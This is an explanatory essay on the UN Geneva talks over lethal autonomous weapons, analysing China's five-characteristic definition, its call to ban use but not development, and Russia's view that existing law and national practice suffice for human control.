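# Chinese and Russian positions on human control of autonomous weapons

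## The Geneva talks and the vocabulary of human control

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, but no treaty defines them. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need rules of their own. China and Russia take part, and both maintain that humans must stay in control of these weapons, but they mean different things by control and want different rules.

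### Remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons

Suppose an artillery unit launches a small armed drone over a stretch of road to destroy tanks. The drone circles while its software checks the camera image for anything that looks like a tank. When the match is good enough, the drone dives and explodes. The soldiers chose the road and the kind of target but not this particular tank, and they may learn only afterwards that the drone hit anything.

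The same drone is a remote-controlled weapon if a soldier instead watches the video, steers the aircraft and gives the command to strike. An automatic weapon reacts to a fixed trigger, as a landmine explodes under whatever presses on it, whether a tank or a school bus. The autonomous drone classifies what it detects, so its operators know what type of target it will attack but not which one, or exactly when and where.

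Automatic and autonomous weapons are hard to tell apart. Guns that defend warships against missiles have for decades been able to track and fire at anything that approaches fast enough, and people call them either automatic or autonomous. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes autonomy as a spectrum, on which functions of the same weapon can fall at different points, and warns against setting a threshold by technical criteria alone. France and Germany still tried to set one, and their proposal inspired a draft that would have prohibited "fully" autonomous weapons and regulated "partially" autonomous ones, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a survey of the 2021 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Several delegations doubted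 that anyone could regulate weapons by level of autonomy.

In September 2026 the states in Geneva settled on a working description. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, gives the wording: a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and no intervention by a human operator. The word "capable" is important. The Chair of the talks explained on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of the session, that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. The drone over the road therefore fits the description even if its unit usually steers it by hand. It also fits although the soldiers told it to look for tanks, because the drone itself still finds the individual tank.

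Sari worries that the term "weapon" could cover too much. In a military network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, another may confirm it, and a launcher elsewhere may fire. The "weapon" is then a different set of machines each time, and a sensor might count as part of it merely because it could supply data.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and striking. With a human *in* the loop, a drone sends back a picture of a tank and waits until someone approves the strike. With a human *on* the loop, the drone attacks by itself while someone watches and can call off the attack. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after launch.

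These terms are handy, but they describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Changing a software setting can switch the drone from one mode to another, and so can an enemy who jams its radio link, if its makers have programmed it to carry on alone. Supervision also depends on time. A person watching one drone with ten seconds to stop it is in a very different position from a person watching forty with one second, yet both are on the loop. Even a human in the loop may simply approve whatever the system recommends, a habit researchers call automation bias.

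The loop also covers only the attack, but people shape a weapon's behaviour long before then. The 2018 United Nations report lists the stages at which people interact with the weapon: political direction before development, research and development, testing and certification, deployment and training, use and abort, and assessment afterwards. Engineers choose the images from which the drone's software learns. Testers may find that it mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks. A commander can then limit the drone to a single strike, against armoured vehicles only, on four kilometres of road and within thirty minutes. Nobody is in the loop when the drone dives, but its operators can foresee the outcome fairly well. One of the main disputes in Geneva is whether such limits are enough to count as human control or whether a person must also be able to step in.

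### The CCW and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. The GGE has met since 2017. Despite its name, it is made up of government delegations and is open to every party to the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, and campaign groups also attend.

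The GGE works and adopts its reports by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. The conferences of all the parties, which decide what to do with the GGE's reports, follow the same practice, so any one of the treaty's 128 parties can stop a decision at either level. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, a project that monitors state positions, found 76 states in favour of negotiations based on the GGE's draft. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority that might have been enough under a voting rule. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the Review Conference of November 2026 ended with two more years of talks and no commitment to binding rules.

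States rarely need to use this veto openly. A delegation can signal that it will not accept a phrase, and the Chair then looks for a weaker one. The resulting text tends towards what the most reluctant state will accept. States that tolerate this value the CCW because the main military powers take part and cannot be outvoted.

### The rules of attack and the weapons review

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, and no state in the GGE disputes this. Three of its rules matter most here:

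- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage.
- **Precautions:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

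A tank is a fairly easy case for distinction because it is a military object wherever it stands. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily. Software can recognise a bus without detecting whether it is carrying soldiers or ordinary passengers. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and to prohibit those that target people. Proportionality is harder to automate. If the tank is parked beside an apartment block, recognising it correctly does not establish whether destroying it would justify the likely deaths next door.

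Bruun reports that participants in the 2021 talks disagreed over whether the law requires a human to make that judgement. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC were among those who argued that these rules call for value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law contains no explicit requirement of human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might even improve compliance. Both positions have merit. The rules address people, and words such as "excessive" assume that a person is making a judgement. But the rules do not specify when that person must make it, and a commander can do at least some of the weighing before launch.

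Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, imposes another, earlier duty. Each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out this weapons review itself and need not publish the result, and no outside body inspects the work. China and Russia are parties to the protocol, while the United States and Türkiye are not. The review works better for a rifle or a shell, which stays the same for decades, than for a weapon whose behaviour changes with each software update.

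### From the Guiding Principles to the rolling text

The GGE's first substantial agreement was a list of 11 Guiding Principles, which it adopted in 2019. It had drawn up ten "possible" principles the year before. One was that "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", on the grounds that accountability cannot pass to machines. The 2019 list keeps this idea and, in Bruun's summary, adds that lawful use of the weapons needs various types and degrees of human-machine interaction.

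Responsibility is a weaker demand than control, because a commander can be held responsible in court for a strike he could not have stopped. States that otherwise disagreed could accept the principle of human responsibility, since it left open how much influence a human must have over the weapon. When the GGE tried to settle this in 2021, delegations argued over whether to use "control", "judgement" or "involvement". Most favoured "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those opposed, and the group, which works by consensus, dropped the term.

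In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last words allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that did not to work on the same document. From 2024 the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft, called the "rolling text", and revised it after each round of comments.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December, gets round the quarrel of 2021 by using both words. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with the law. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount of control may vary with the weapon and the setting, so the phrase by itself fixes no minimum. The measures listed under it are more definite. States should:

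- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

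Hardly anything on the list requires a human in the loop, so a weapon could attack without anyone's approval and still comply if people had set tight limits beforehand. The draft also calls on states to test the weapons realistically and to repeat the legal review after any modification that significantly affects target selection.

The GGE adopted its final version in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after the Chair had proposed stopping the clock on a session due to end on the 4th. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the fact that the report still treats human control and judgement as necessary for compliance with the law. But after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, the report lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and the requirements that weapons be predictable,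 reliable, explainable and traceable. The ICRC had argued in August that human control means little unless the weapon's functions are adequately predictable and reliable, and it is hard to see how a commander could set sensible limits for a machine whose behaviour he cannot predict.

Delegations also interpreted the remaining wording differently. Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

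### China and Russia side by side

China would prohibit only autonomous weapons that meet five restrictive criteria, including full autonomy and the impossibility of terminating the weapon once it is running. It has called for a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them, and since 2022 it has divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. Russia considers existing law sufficient and looks for control in design, testing and the responsibility of commanders. Both restated their views in September 2026, days after the GGE had finished, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Russian delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted its "specific forms and methods" left to each state and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions.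 The Chinese delegate spoke much more briefly, in favour of "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention", and did not mention human control. Both welcomed the GGE's report and wanted the next mandate to rest on consensus, which would preserve their vetoes. At the March 2026 session, Russia took the floor more often than any other state, by Automated Decision Research's count, while China was not among the 26 countries that spoke five times or more.

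## China's five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon

In April 2018 China gave the GGE a position paper that describes a lethal autonomous weapon by five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. States had not agreed on a definition, and several were proposing their own.

In a statement of October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and wanted states to agree first on working characterisations and the scope of regulation. The scope of any treaty that China would join therefore depends heavily on what the five characteristics mean and how they combine.

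### What each characteristic requires

In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the American analyst Elsa Kania quotes the five characteristics and discusses what they leave out.

Lethality means that the weapon carries enough explosive, or has some other means, to kill. This excludes reconnaissance drones and radio jammers, however independently they operate, but includes weapons meant for destroying equipment, since a warhead that can wreck a radar can also kill its crew. In April 2018, some delegations doubted that a definition should depend on lethality and wanted to examine the term in light of the use of force more generally, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) defends the criterion by arguing that discussions straying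 from lethality would be contrary to the goal of the CCW. This argument is odd because the same paper holds up the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which do not kill, as a model.

By autonomy China means an "absence of human intervention and control" from the beginning of the weapon's task to the end. The task is best read as starting at activation, because somebody decides to launch every weapon, and no weapon could qualify if the task included the launch. To count as autonomous, a weapon must then operate without anyone steering it, approving its targets or supervising it. China's 2022 paper divides an attack into links such as observation, orientation, decision and action. A drone that searches, tracks and aims by itself but waits for a soldier's permission to strike is not autonomous in China's sense.

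Impossibility of termination means that "once started there is no way to terminate the device". Many ordinary weapons have this characteristic, including bullets and artillery shells, but these are in the air only for seconds or minutes. The lack of an off switch matters much more for a drone that circles for hours. Kania points out that a weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction would fall outside the definition. China's wording sets no standard for how good the failsafe must be, so a radio link that the enemy can jam might be enough. It is also unclear whether a self-destruct timer counts as a way to terminate the device. In April 2018, delegations discussed whether the talks should cover systems with a manual override or a self-destruct function, and there was a feeling that the "stop button" could wait for a later discussion.

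Impossibility of termination overlaps with autonomy. If the "absence" of human control means that nobody *can* intervene, then nobody can terminate the weapon either, and impossibility of termination adds nothing. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, paraphrases China's autonomy criterion in this sense in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). But if "absence" means only that nobody *does* intervene, a drone with an abort switch that its crew never touches is autonomous and can still be terminated. The second reading is probably better because it makes neither characteristic redundant.

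Indiscriminate effect means that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The legal concept of an indiscriminate attack is broader. Under Additional Protocol I, it includes attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one. A drone that looks for tanks but constantly confuses them with tractors might well fail this legal standard. On a literal reading, however, it lacks China's characteristic, because it attacks only what it identifies, often wrongly, as a tank.

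Evolution means that the device learns by itself through contact with its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations". Most image-recognition software learns before deployment, from pictures that engineers have chosen, and then stays fixed until someone updates it. A weapon that uses such software does not evolve in China's sense. A weapon that keeps learning in the field would meet the definition only if it could also learn to do things that people did not expect.

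Indiscriminate effect and evolution are also hard to reconcile, because a device needs far more intelligence to teach itself new functions than to attack everything. The definition describes a machine that can learn enough to surprise its makers but still does not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

### Ordinary military usage

The Chinese military uses a much broader definition. Kania cites the dictionary of military terminology of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which in 2011 defined an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". A weapon can fit this definition even if a soldier supervises it and can abort its attack. A weapon that fits it can hardly fit the diplomatic definition, because it distinguishes enemy targets and so does not attack regardless of target.

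A similar gap appears in *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It defines intelligent weapons as weapons that use AI, sensors and automation to achieve "a certain level" of autonomous decision-making, target recognition, tracking and attack. The working group compiled this entry from the views of Chinese scholars over two decades. The entry adds that humans should keep the ability to intervene when such weapons reach higher levels of autonomy. For lethal autonomous weapons, the glossary uses the official five characteristics.

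Manufacturers use the word "autonomous" even more loosely. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, discusses Chinese systems "described or advertised" as autonomous or intelligentized, the military's term for using AI throughout warfare. These systems build on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and outsiders find it hard to tell how sophisticated they are. So when a Chinese company advertises a weapon as autonomous, it is not admitting that the weapon is one Chinese diplomats would ban.

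### Six weapons compared

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, only one of the 32 possible combinations of characteristics qualifies. The definition would then exclude a weapon that nobody can stop, one that attacks anyone or one that teaches itself new behaviour, as long as it lacked at least one other characteristic.

The table applies the test to six kinds of weapon. "Yes" means the weapon has the characteristic. The ship defence gun and the torpedo vessel both came up in the GGE in April 2018. The gun engages incoming targets within defined parameters. The torpedo vessel, an underwater vessel then under development, compares what its sonar picks up with a register of ships to spare civilian ones.

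| Weapon | Lethality | Autonomy | Impossible to terminate | Indiscriminate effect | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Yes, unless it can deactivate itself | Yes | No |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Yes | Yes, after launch | Depends on the model | No, it seeks radar signals | No |
| Automatic ship defence gun | Yes | No, if the crew supervises it | No, the crew can switch it off | No, it has set parameters | No |
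| Drone with machine-vision guidance for the final dive | Yes | No, the pilot picks the target | Often yes, in the last seconds | No | No |
| Swarm of armed drones under supervision | Yes | No | No, if the abort command works | Depends on the software | Possibly |
| Torpedo vessel with a ship register | Yes | Yes, if nobody supervises it | Depends on the design | No, it sorts ships | No |

None of the six meets the definition. The landmine comes closest, with every characteristic except evolution, although it contains no computer. Including it in a list of autonomous weapons is reasonable, since UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, an explainer by the United Nations' disarmament office, counts mines among the weapons with autonomous functions because they operate by themselves on a trigger once someone has activated them. The evolution requirement therefore has a practical purpose that critics tend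 to overlook. It keeps a definition written for future weapons from covering an old one that already has its own rules.

An anti-radar loitering munition is a harder case. It waits over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it and destroys itself. Its operators choose the area and the kind of signal, but no one has to approve the strike, and with some designs no one can stop it. Because it selects and attacks its target by itself, it fits the working description that the GGE adopted in September 2026. China's definition would exclude it even if the radar were on a hospital roof, for two separate reasons. The munition seeks a specific kind of target, and it does not learn.

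Whether the drone with machine-vision guidance is autonomous depends on whether the pilot or the software found the target. In the table, a pilot locks on to a vehicle, and the software completes the dive after jamming cuts the link. If the software had also found the vehicle, the drone would be autonomous and perhaps impossible to terminate. But it would still be looking for vehicles, so it would not be indiscriminate, and it would not evolve. The swarm might be the most advanced of the six weapons and could even learn in flight, but a working abort command is enough to exclude it.

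The tank-hunting drone from the first section would have all five characteristics if someone removed its abort link and time limit, deleted the software that distinguishes tanks from other things, and let it rewrite its own behaviour in flight until it did things its makers had not foreseen. Nearly all of these changes would make the drone less useful to the army that owns it.

### "Not limited to" and "all of the five"

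China's 2022 paper repeats the five characteristics almost word for word, but only to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, as opposed to "acceptable" ones that stay under human control. In 2018 they described all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked any one of them was outside the GGE's scope. The 2022 paper describes its general subject much more broadly, as autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal payload. This now includes a radar-hunting munition without evolution, though China's proposed prohibition would still not cover it.

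The paper also seems to contradict itself about the test. In one paragraph the characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five, which looks like an open list. The next paragraph proposes working towards a legal prohibition of systems "with all of the five characteristics", which looks like a closed one. At least three readings are possible:

- The five are examples, as lawyers often intend when they write "including but not limited to". A weapon might then be unacceptable because of only some of them, or because of something else entirely.
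- The five are a minimum. An unacceptable weapon must have all of them, and states may add further conditions.
- Having all five is enough to make a weapon unacceptable, but other weapons might be unacceptable too. China has simply proposed no prohibition for those yet.

Under the second reading, "not limited to" makes the prohibited class smaller, although the phrase sounds as if it would allow more to be prohibited. A weapon must meet all five conditions, so if states add a sixth, fewer weapons qualify. The CISS glossary supports this reading. It explains that, under China's position, unacceptable systems "should meet, but not be limited to" the five conditions.

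The grammar is weak evidence either way. An English version that China (2022) circulated in July, before the United Nations issued the paper in August, was labelled an unofficial translation, and "should include but not limited to" is ungrammatical. The glossary's wording deserves somewhat more trust because it comes from scholars who cite the Chinese text, but it is not the government's own. The paragraph that proposes a legal instrument is the safest evidence. In it, China asks for a prohibition only where all five characteristics are present, so the test for prohibition is cumulative under any of the three readings. Mako also reads the characteristics as cumulative and finds the threshold unchanged in China's contributions through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

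In the 2022 paper, an acceptable weapon is one that people can suspend at any time. Under the third reading, an unstoppable weapon with only four of the characteristics is therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and China could still declare it unacceptable later without contradicting anything it has written.

Other changes from 2018 to 2022 are small. "Indiscriminate effect" became "indiscriminate killing", and what cannot be terminated changed from "the device" to "the operation". More importantly, China ends the passage on prohibition by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution" because the technology is still developing. This amounts to conceding that nobody can yet measure those two characteristics reliably.

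The shift in purpose also explains how China could accept the much wider description in the report of the GGE on LAWS. That description, provisionally agreed by December 2025, leaves out termination, indiscriminate effect and learning. Accepting it in place of the 2018 definition would have been a defeat for China. But since 2022 China has kept the five characteristics for the much smaller group of weapons it wants to ban, so it can accept a broad description of the weapons under discussion.

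### Would anyone build such a weapon?

*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) contrasts China's repeated support for a ban with its narrow understanding of what the ban would cover. In excerpts quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Qiao-Franco and Bode write that China's definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for legal regulation. A commenter on the post wrote that the law would apply to nothing anyone would have tried to make, except an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence.

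Kania's remarks on the PLA partly support this. In 2018 she thought the Chinese military was unlikely to deploy fully autonomous "killer robots", partly because the technology was brittle and partly because Chinese commanders value centralised control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. Such an army would probably have little use for a weapon it cannot switch off, so China would be giving up something it does not want.

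The objection goes a little too far, because armies have wanted landmines, which nobody supervises, nobody can easily recall and which explode under whoever steps on them. Armies accepted this because mines are cheap and guard ground without soldiers. Of the five characteristics, only evolution beyond human expectations is hard to imagine anyone ordering, and a weapon might acquire it by accident. If a state built a drone that learns in flight, and both its abort link and its target recognition failed, the drone might then meet the definition even though nobody designed it to.

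Qiao-Franco and Bode also interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE, who rejected the word "narrow". The delegates argued that fast-advancing technology could soon produce weapons with zero human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. Their concern about oversight is reasonable, since software can already find and attack targets without human help. But zero oversight involves only one of the five characteristics, autonomy, or at most two, if it also implies impossibility of termination. The delegates' argument does not explain why a weapon must also attack indiscriminately and evolve before states should prohibit it. If weapons without oversight are the danger, a definition with two or three characteristics would cover them better.

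### Indiscriminate weapons and existing law

A second difficulty is that the fourth characteristic on China's list, killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, would already make a weapon illegal. Additional Protocol I, which China has joined, prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and a state that honestly reviewed such a weapon under Article 36 could not approve it. The other four characteristics only narrow the group of weapons covered, so the proposed ban would not outlaw any weapon that is now lawful.

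Conversely, Mako objects that weapons may fall short of the five characteristics and their use could still violate the law in practice, for example if they fail to distinguish civilians from combatants reliably or misjudge proportionality in a crowded place. Responsibility for a violation is also harder to assign when a machine performed much of the task and a person was involved only to an "appropriate" degree. These are the weapons armies are likely to buy, and China's proposed prohibition would not cover them.

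Defenders of the definition can answer that states sometimes ban a weapon even though general rules arguably cover it. China itself cites the protocol on blinding lasers, which the CCW's members adopted in 1995. The law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed over whether that rule covered deliberate blinding. The protocol settled the matter before armies had deployed the lasers widely. It covered only lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, not rangefinders or other military lasers.

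The precedent gives China's case only limited support. The 1995 protocol addressed an active legal dispute, whereas no government argues that killing regardless of target is lawful. A specific ban could still have modest benefits. It would be simpler to teach and cite, and it could stigmatise a type of machine before anyone builds one.

### The trouble with evolution

Another reader of the forum post asked whether the evolution requirement is "a little vague" for AI agents with external memory or few-shot learning. External memory lets an agent store notes and consult them later, and few-shot learning means picking up a task from a handful of examples. In both cases the system behaves differently afterwards, even though its underlying model has not changed.

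China's wording does not make clear when a weapon's learning counts as evolution. A drone that updates its map when it finds a bridge destroyed has learned from its environment, but hardly anyone would call this evolution, and China's description probably does not cover it. A drone that starts attacking fuel trucks because it has inferred that tanks need fuel has gained a new function, so it is covered. The wording gives no way to decide cases in between, such as a drone that changes how it identifies tanks after seeing several under camouflage nets.

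"Exceeding human expectations" is also hard to apply in advance. A weapons reviewer can examine whether a system is able to learn, but cannot list the unexpected things it will do. It is also unclear whose expectations count, since the engineers may have foreseen a behaviour that surprises the soldiers. A government could defend almost any learning weapon by saying it had expected the weapon to change. The CISS glossary uses "exceeding human prediction" instead, which rules out the sense in which a product exceeds expectations by being very good, but is no easier to test.

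Delegations in April 2018 were already discussing more concrete wording. Some wanted to rule out systems that could keep giving themselves new purposes, and others worried about machines that could redefine their own targets. The rolling text similarly limits systems that change their own mission parameters. A reviewer can apply such a rule by checking a system against its permitted targets, area and time limit. The rule also covers uncontrolled learning whatever the weapon's other characteristics. China's definition makes such learning the last of five required conditions, so the ban would not cover a weapon that can be switched off, however alarming its learning.

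### Kania's charge of strategic ambiguity

Kania's criticism is about what China gains from the definition. She sees "a degree of strategic ambiguity" in China's diplomacy and a preference for keeping options open. In December 2016, China had supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons. The April 2018 paper left out that support, but a few days later the Chinese delegation called for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that the ban would cover use but not development or production. On the day of the call, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

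Kania argues that this definition lets China appear to side with the states that want a ban, while exempting any weapon that has even limited human involvement, can tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones or has a shutdown failsafe. A treaty on these terms could be merely symbolic and implicitly legitimise everything it left out. She connects this with the PLA's idea of legal warfare, which uses law to restrict and delegitimise an opponent, and wonders whether China hoped to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose militaries have to pay more attention to public opinion.

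The swarm contest shows that a ban under this definition would restrict China little, but it does not show what the diplomats intended. Kania only suggests a motive, writing that China "might be" ambiguous for this reason. Dropping the 2016 language and then calling for a ban within days could have been a calculated manoeuvre or poor coordination. The PLA's legal warfare doctrine is general and was not written for these talks. Still, her point about legitimising other weapons does not depend on motive. If states adopted a protocol that banned only weapons with all five characteristics, the owner of a weapon with four could argue that governments had considered that kind of weapon and chosen not to ban it.

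China's definition is vague about evolution but otherwise fairly strict, so "ambiguity" is perhaps not the best word for it. The ambiguity arises when China says it supports banning "fully autonomous" weapons, because most listeners will think of any weapon that chooses its own targets, while China means a much rarer kind of weapon.

### The case for a narrow core

The best argument for the definition is that governments might agree to it. In a body that works by consensus, a narrow ban that everyone accepts may be worth more than a broad one that is never adopted. China writes in its 2022 paper that the technology behind these weapons also has civilian uses, and that broader discussions will create more disagreement and make any outcome harder to reach. It adds that autonomy in some links of an attack need not cause indiscriminate effects, so a general prohibition could undermine legitimate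 defence. For example, a ban on every weapon that can select and engage a target without help would include the ship defence gun, which protects sailors from missiles too fast for them to shoot down by hand, and no navy would accept it.

So far the narrow ban has not attracted the states it would need. During the April 2018 session at which China presented its definition, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States ruled out negotiating any new law on fully autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They were responding to many proposals, most of them more ambitious than China's, so their refusal doesn't clearly show how they viewed China's. But it suggests that they objected to any new law, in which case a narrower definition would not have won them over.

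One can also defend the five characteristics as describing an extreme case that everybody agrees is intolerable. States could start from that case and ask how much supervision is enough, or how quickly a person must be able to stop an attack. It would then not matter that no existing weapon meets the definition. This approach is reasonable as long as somebody does the further work, and China's request in 2022 for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution pointed in that direction. But in March 2026, Mako found no new Chinese working papers in that year's consultations and no change in the threshold.

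## China's call to ban use but not development

The five characteristics determine which weapons China would ban, but the ban would cover only their use. On 13 April 2018, the last day of that spring's GGE session, China's delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", as quoted by Kania. When campaigners asked what this meant, the delegation confirmed that the ban would be "limited to use only", the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported the same day. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2018), counted China among 26 states in favour of a ban, but marked it with an asterisk because its call did not extend to development or production.

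Other states on the list wanted a much broader ban. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of national positions, quotes Algeria's 2016 call to prohibit the weapons' "acquisition, design, development, testing, deployment and transfer and use". China was not quite alone in its narrower approach, since Belgium's parliament endorsed a ban on use in July 2018.

### From the 2016 paper to the 2018 call

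China had backed a treaty sixteen months earlier, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016). China doubted that autonomous weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, thought they could not make proportionate decisions, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. It argued that weapons reviews could not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore wanted a binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", like the one on blinding lasers, to close what it saw as a gap in the law.

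China was already thinking in terms of use in 2016, so it was not retreating under questioning when it confirmed in 2018 that its proposed ban covered only use. The proposed rule had become stricter by then, because a protocol on "issues related to the use" of a weapon might only set conditions, whereas in 2018 China wanted a ban. It also covered far fewer weapons, because China had not yet proposed a definition in 2016 and by April 2018 had one that hardly any weapon could meet.

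In the position paper it submitted for the April 2018 session, China called for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and opposed any "prejudged outcome" that could hold back progress in AI, according to Kania. The paper did not ask for a protocol. The timetable may explain part of the difference between the paper and China's later call, since a paper about definitions did not have to mention a treaty. Wareham reports that the Chair had invited papers in advance, and that a general exchange of views on Monday was followed by three sessions on definitions and three on human-machine interaction. China made its call on Friday, the day of the session on the "way ahead".

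China could have asked for a treaty in its working paper, as the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, did in its paper for the same session. China may have thought that a written request would prejudge the outcome before states had agreed what they were discussing. It may also have wanted to make the commitment only orally, since a delegation can qualify a spoken statement within hours. Neither Kania nor the campaign reports an explanation from the delegation.

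### Whether the harm comes from use

They also do not report why China limited the ban to use. The case for such a limit has three premises: the harm comes from use, nobody can separate weapons development from civilian research, and nobody can verify that a state has stopped developing a weapon. China's 2016 and 2022 papers contain material that could support the first two premises, but they do not mention verification, a standard worry in arms control.

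The premise that harm comes from a weapon's use is appealing because a stored weapon does no harm. China's 2016 objections about distinction, proportionality and accountability all concerned what happens in an attack. The CCW also fits this view. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes the convention's protocols as banning or restricting the use of specific types of weapon.

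The clearest precedent is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but let states keep making and storing them. Many governments joined with a reservation that they could retaliate if an enemy used gas first, so in practice the protocol was largely a promise not to use such weapons first. Its record is mixed. Britain and Germany both held gas in the Second World War and did not use it against each other on the battlefield, though fear of retaliation probably mattered at least as much as the law. Italy and Iraq had both joined the protocol, but Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

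A ban on use alone leaves states with weapons ready to use, and they must obey it in wartime, when they have the strongest reasons to break it. China's proposal also leaves open whether a state could retaliate in kind. A right to retaliate would be especially problematic for autonomous weapons, because the two sides might disagree about whether the original attack had used them.

China's own statements give reasons to ban development as well as use. In the 2016 paper, China warned that the "development and use" of these weapons would lower the threshold and cost of war and make wars more frequent. If development contributes to that danger, a ban that begins with use comes too late. China also defines these weapons as ones that nobody can stop, that attack regardless of target and that learn in unexpected ways. Such a weapon could easily kill people in a field test, because the usual assumption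 that developers remain in control until a war starts does not hold for a weapon defined partly by loss of control.

### Whether development can be separated from civilian research

Software that helps a delivery drone avoid trees can also guide an armed drone, and software that recognises vehicles can be used for traffic surveys or for attacks. In 2022 China warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' rights to use such technologies peacefully. Civilian and military AI are especially difficult to separate in China because of what Kania calls the national strategy of "civil-military fusion".

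The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons, even though the research behind them also has peaceful uses. Members may still study dangerous microbes if the work has a peaceful purpose and the type and amount of material fit that purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but not to fill a bomb. China belongs to this convention and to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which takes a similar approach to industrial chemicals. One of these is chlorine, which is used to purify water but was also one of the first poison gases used in war.

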